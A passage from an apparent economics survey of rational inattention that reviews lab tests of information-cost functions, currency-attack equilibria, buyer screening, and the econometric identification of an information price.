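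At the three higher priors, 35, 27 and 29 per cent of the subjects who should have stopped looking always named the likelier state, compared with 0, 7 and 13 per cent of those who should have carried on. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most subjects who should have stopped did not. Among those who should have kept the same beliefs, only one of six comparisons showed a change significant at the 10 per cent level. This is weak support because the three groups contained only 28, 10 and 8 people. Variation in a subject's costs from one screen to the next would also produce departures from the first prediction, about when subjects stop looking, since a person will look at an unusually easy screen that they would normally skip.

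Denti points out that an experiment like this can't reject UPS costs in general, because the available actions and payoffs never change. For any data in which subjects act optimally on their beliefs, we can set the potential φ(p) equal to the best expected payoff at belief p. Every way of learning then costs exactly what it is worth, so subjects are indifferent among them and any pattern of posteriors is optimal. The argument that posteriors must stay the same when the prior changes requires a strictly convex potential, which Caplin and colleagues assume and Denti does not. Without that assumption, a test has to vary the payoffs along with the prior.

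Denti's own test uses the beliefs that people's choices reveal as the stakes rise. In problems like the matching problem, a posterior-separable cost requires both revealed posteriors to move outwards or stay where they are. The averages in the incentive experiment meet this condition. The revealed beliefs in the first state are 0.30 and 0.65 at 5 points and 0.23 and 0.74 at 95 points, and the pair at each incentive level encloses the one before. But averages can hide violations by individuals, and Bordoli and Iijima report that Dean and Neligh's data are inconsistent with Denti's conditions. Denti suggests using convex transformations of posterior-separable costs instead, such as a power of mutual information.

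Bordoli and Iijima add simpler evidence from an experiment with two states and three actions. Dean and Neligh designed it to test Matějka and McKay's prediction that adding an option can make an existing one more popular. The 28 subjects faced two menus 75 times each, in random order. One menu offered a safe 50 points and a bet that paid less than 50 in the first state and slightly more than 50 in the second. The other also included an option that paid 100 points in the first state and nothing in the second. In the second state, subjects chose the bet 28 per cent of the time from the smaller menu and 56 per cent from the larger one.

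Many subjects also used all three actions. Under a posterior-separable cost, two actions are enough when there are two states. A third is worth using only if its net utility also touches the highest chord, which would be a coincidence for one person and is unlikely to hold for many. Subjects with a posterior-separable cost at each moment could still produce these data if their attention drifted over the 75 repetitions. Bordoli and Iijima show that a simple Rényi cost also accounts for the use of all three actions.

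Model fitting supports the same conclusion. In Dean and Neligh's experiment with changing priors, the model in which cost is a power of mutual information best described 43 per cent of subjects, more than any other. It was also the only candidate that does not imply locally invariant posteriors.

### Nearby states

In a clearer test, behaviour violated compression invariance. In a session with 23 subjects, the number of red balls could take between 8 and 20 equally likely values around 50, and subjects earned $10 for correctly saying which half of the range it was in. All values in the same half have the same payoffs, so a person with a mutual information cost would be equally accurate at each of them. The subjects made more mistakes near the middle, and their accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher for each ball further from 50.

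Hébert and Woodford (2017), in *Rational Inattention with Sequential Information Sampling*, cite similar evidence from an experiment by Dewan and Neligh in which people estimated the number of dots in a picture. Whether compression invariance fails may depend on the kind of task. In a 2017 draft by Dean and Neligh, it was a reasonable approximation when people had to recognise letters, a task where no state is obviously near another. They left this treatment out of the 2018 version for brevity.

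Neighbourhood-based costs, which make similar states harder to tell apart, fit the ball data much better than mutual information, with a score of 326 against 485. With only two states, however, they reduce to mutual information and predict that accuracy rises too quickly with rewards. Fitted to both experiments together, the neighbourhood model scores 1690, no better than plain mutual information at 1689, while a model combining neighbourhoods with generalised entropy scores 647. Total information, which Dean and Neligh didn't fit, would have the same problem. It can make nearby states costly to separate, but with two states and equal coefficients it is the Wald cost, under which predicted accuracy also rises too quickly.

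Each of these tests assumes that people allocate their attention optimally, given their costs. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, tests that assumption, but not the form of the cost, with data on millions of online chess moves. The paper compares the benefit of thinking longer, a better move, with its cost, less time for later moves. Strong players equalised the two at the margin. Weak players spent too long on their moves, and players short of time also departed from the model.

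Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, asked people how much they would pay to make a task easier. A small increase in the reward for a correct answer should raise the net value of each version of the task by that increase times the person's accuracy in it. Willingness to pay for the easier version should therefore rise by the increase times the gap in accuracy. In every experiment, willingness to pay rose by less than this, even after practice and feedback. De Oliveira and Mensch derive their axioms from people's choices between menus before learning. If people misjudge their own costs, those choices may reveal a different cost from the one that governs their attention afterwards.

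### An attack on a currency

Whether behaviour jumps or changes smoothly in these experiments can determine how many equilibria a game has. Hébert and Woodford show this with regime-change games, which economists use to study bank runs and attacks on fixed exchange rates.

Let x measure how weak a currency is, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each of many speculators decides whether to attack, and the exchange rate collapses if at least a share 1 − x of them attack. Attacking costs t and pays 1 if the rate collapses. If everyone sees x exactly, the game has many equilibria, because attacking is worthwhile only when enough others attack. In 1998 Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed that small private errors in observing x can leave only one equilibrium. In 2015 Ming Yang let players choose their information at a mutual information cost and found many equilibria again.

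Suppose everyone expects a collapse whenever x is at least some threshold x*. The payoff from attacking is then 1 − t above the threshold and −t below it. Because mutual information does not depend on the distance between states, each speculator attacks with one probability everywhere above x* and a lower one everywhere below it. The expectation is correct as long as the higher probability is at least 1 − x* and the lower one is at most 1 − x*, and many thresholds can meet this condition.

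With t = 0.5 and λ = 0.25, the speculator's problem is the same as the matching problem, with final beliefs of 0.119 and 0.881. If speculators expect a threshold of 0.7, 70 per cent of them attack above it, where 30 per cent is enough to make the rate fall, and 4 per cent attack below it. If they expect a threshold of 0.3, 96 per cent attack above it, where 70 per cent is enough, and 30 per cent attack below it. Every threshold between 0.135 and 0.865 is self-fulfilling in the same way.

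Now replace mutual information with the average Fisher information, the limit of neighbourhood-based costs on a line. Write s(x) for the probability of attacking and u(x) for the payoff from doing so. The speculator maximises the integral over x of

u(x)s(x) − k s′(x)²/[s(x)(1 − s(x))].

Because this cost rules out jumps in s, the speculators' expectations are correct only if the share attacking exactly at the threshold equals 1 − x*, and only certain thresholds meet this condition.

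A standard result in the calculus of variations gives that share. Since u is constant on each side of the threshold, the sum u s + k s′²/[s(1 − s)] is also constant on each side. At both ends of the range s′ is zero. So just above the threshold the sum equals (1 − t)s(1), and just below it equals −t s(0). The two sums at the threshold differ only by the jump in u, which is 1, times s(x*). Therefore

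s(x*) = (1 − t)s(1) + t s(0).

When the information cost is small, speculators almost always attack a currency that is certain to fall and almost never attack one that is certain to survive, so s(x*) is close to 1 − t. The threshold is then close to t, or 0.5 in the example. A government can therefore reliably move the threshold by making attacks more expensive, which raises t, whereas under mutual information a higher t shifts the range of possible thresholds but may not shift the one speculators expect.

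Hébert and Woodford note that in laboratory versions of these games the frequency of investing follows an S-shaped curve, and that historical studies find failures more likely among banks with worse fundamentals. Both findings fit the distance-sensitive cost. Economists can't easily use real episodes to decide which cost is right, since they cannot measure the fundamental precisely enough to distinguish a steep curve from a jump.

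The choice of cost also matters without strategic interaction. Suppose a firm loses w times the squared error of its estimate of a normally distributed quantity. If information costs λ times mutual information, the best posterior variance is λ/(2w), so doubling w halves it. Under average Fisher information, the cost of a normal signal is proportional to its precision, so the best variance is proportional to 1/√w and doubling w reduces it by 29 per cent. If there are several correlated quantities and only one affects the firm's profit, a firm with a mutual information cost learns only about that one. With the Fisher cost, its signal also responds to the others, so irrelevant events can change its decisions.

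### Investigating a buyer

The choice of cost matters less in other models. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Coarse Screening*, study a seller who can investigate a buyer before deciding whether to sell and how much to charge, as a bank does with a loan applicant. The buyer reports how much they value the good, and the seller worries that someone who values it slightly more may be pretending to have the reported value. Each result of the investigation has a likelihood ratio z, its probability for the pretender divided by its probability for an honest buyer.

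The leading cost is the average of −2γ ln z over the results an honest buyer would produce, which is 2γ times the KL divergence of the honest buyer's results from the pretender's. It comes from watching a diffusion, as in Morris and Strack's model, and equals the Wald cost, with α = 2γ, for someone already certain that the report is honest. That certainty is appropriate because buyers report honestly in equilibrium. Mutual information computed at that belief would be zero, as it was for the buyer with the unread contract in the bargaining game, and the seller could deter every lie at no cost. The comparison therefore needs a version that stays positive, such as mutual information computed at a fixed reference belief.

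The main finding is that the seller never needs an investigation with more than three possible results. The sale and the payment each switch at a cutoff value of z, and the two cutoffs divide the possible values of z into three stretches. Within each stretch, the value of the seller's best decision is linear in z, so subtracting a strictly convex cost makes the net value strictly concave. The highest chord, or its straight-line extension, can touch each stretch only once, so the best investigation uses at most three values of z. The seller can only use payments between zero and some maximum. Without those limits, the seller has one independent decision left, and two results are enough.

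The choice of cost affects which results can occur. A result with z = 0 proves honesty, because a pretender could never produce it. Under the Wald-type cost, such a result is infinitely costly, so the seller never chooses it. Under mutual information its cost is finite, and Sun and Zhang allow for it as a possible fourth result. Their geometric argument seems to rule out a fourth, however, since z = 0 lies in the first stretch and would replace the other result there.

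In Roger Myerson's theory of optimal selling, buyers below a cutoff never get the good and buyers above it always do. In Sun and Zhang's model, where the seller can investigate the buyer, the probability of trade rises smoothly through a band around the cutoff. The curve resembles the logit rule but lies below it, because the likelihood ratios from the seller's investigation must average to 1.

### Estimating a price of information

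Most applied researchers can't run tests like Dean and Neligh's, because they don't see the state and so can't tell a mistake from an unusual taste. Two econometric papers from November 2026 study what can be learned from ordinary choice data if the cost is mutual information. A parameter is identified if, assuming the model is right, only one value of it could have produced the observed choice probabilities.

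In the study of online workers, Wang considers a job that pays a posted wage and has some further value to each worker, which neither the worker nor the researcher knows at first. Identification requires variation in the wage, which changes the payoff, and in a second characteristic, such as the clarity of the job description, which changes only the cost of learning. The share of workers who accept rises from zero to one as the wage rises, so it can be treated as the cumulative distribution of an implied reservation wage. The moments of this distribution, such as its mean and variance, identify the payoff coefficients and the price of information. A further step separates the effect of costly learning from the distribution of tastes.

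The mean reservation wage is the same under any information cost that doesn't depend on the wage, so assuming the wrong cost of this kind doesn't change the mean. By the envelope theorem, the share of workers who accept is the slope of a worker's best net payoff with respect to the wage component of pay. Everyone refuses without learning at very low wages and accepts without learning at very high ones. Adding up the slopes between these extremes shows that the mean reservation wage is the wage at which the job is worth zero on average. By contrast, the spread of reservation wages reflects both how much tastes vary and how much workers learn about them, and the researcher can separate the two only by assuming a cost function.

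*Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) drops some of Wang's assumptions. Wang needs some observations where the cost of information approaches zero, so that the model becomes an ordinary one with fully informed workers. Kristensen and Zhu don't, and they also allow the prior to be wrong and unknown to the researcher. Given enough variation, the parts of payoffs, beliefs and information costs that depend on observed characteristics are still identified. The prior itself is also identified if people don't differ in unobserved ways; otherwise, recovering it requires assuming that beliefs are not too far from the truth. Little can be learned from options that nobody chooses, which are common when the cost is mutual information.

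Both papers assume the logit rule, which is hard to test with market shares. Wang cites a result by Mogens Fosgerau and co-authors (2020) that rational inattention with more general costs can generate the choice probabilities of random utility models, in which people are fully informed. Models with quite different assumptions about what people know can therefore fit market shares well.

The matching problem shows what an estimated λ would mean if the assumption failed. Suppose the person's true cost is the Wald cost used earlier. A researcher who observes an accuracy of 88.1 per cent at a reward of 1 will estimate λ at 0.5. At a reward of 2, the same person is right 94.4 per cent of the time and the estimate becomes 0.71. Each estimate describes the person's behaviour only at the stakes in the data, not a fixed trait. Using the first estimate to forecast the effect of halving the cost of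 information gives an error rate of 1.8 per cent, but the true rate would be 5.6 per cent.

Wang's forecasts are of this type. If all wages doubled, the elasticity of the average probability of taking a task would be 0.287 at the estimated information costs, 0.068 if those costs were halved and 0.037 with full information. For any cost with a single multiplier, halving the multiplier has the same effect on learning as doubling every payoff. If online workers respond to stakes as weakly as Dean and Neligh's subjects, halving their costs would change what they learn by less than mutual information implies, and the elasticity would fall by less than the forecast drop from 0.287 to 0.068. Even the full-information forecast depends on an assumed cost of learning, because Wang used one to estimate the distribution of tastes.

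A pseudo-true value is the value that the estimate from a misspecified model converges to in large samples. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) argues that such values are relevant to decisions only in special cases. The paper also derives simple confidence intervals that cover the true parameter with the correct average frequency, however large the misspecification, for every prior in the class it studies. These intervals make sense for the effect of wages on a worker's payoff, which has a true value whatever the cost of learning, but a price per nat has no true value to cover if the worker's information cost isn't proportional to mutual information.
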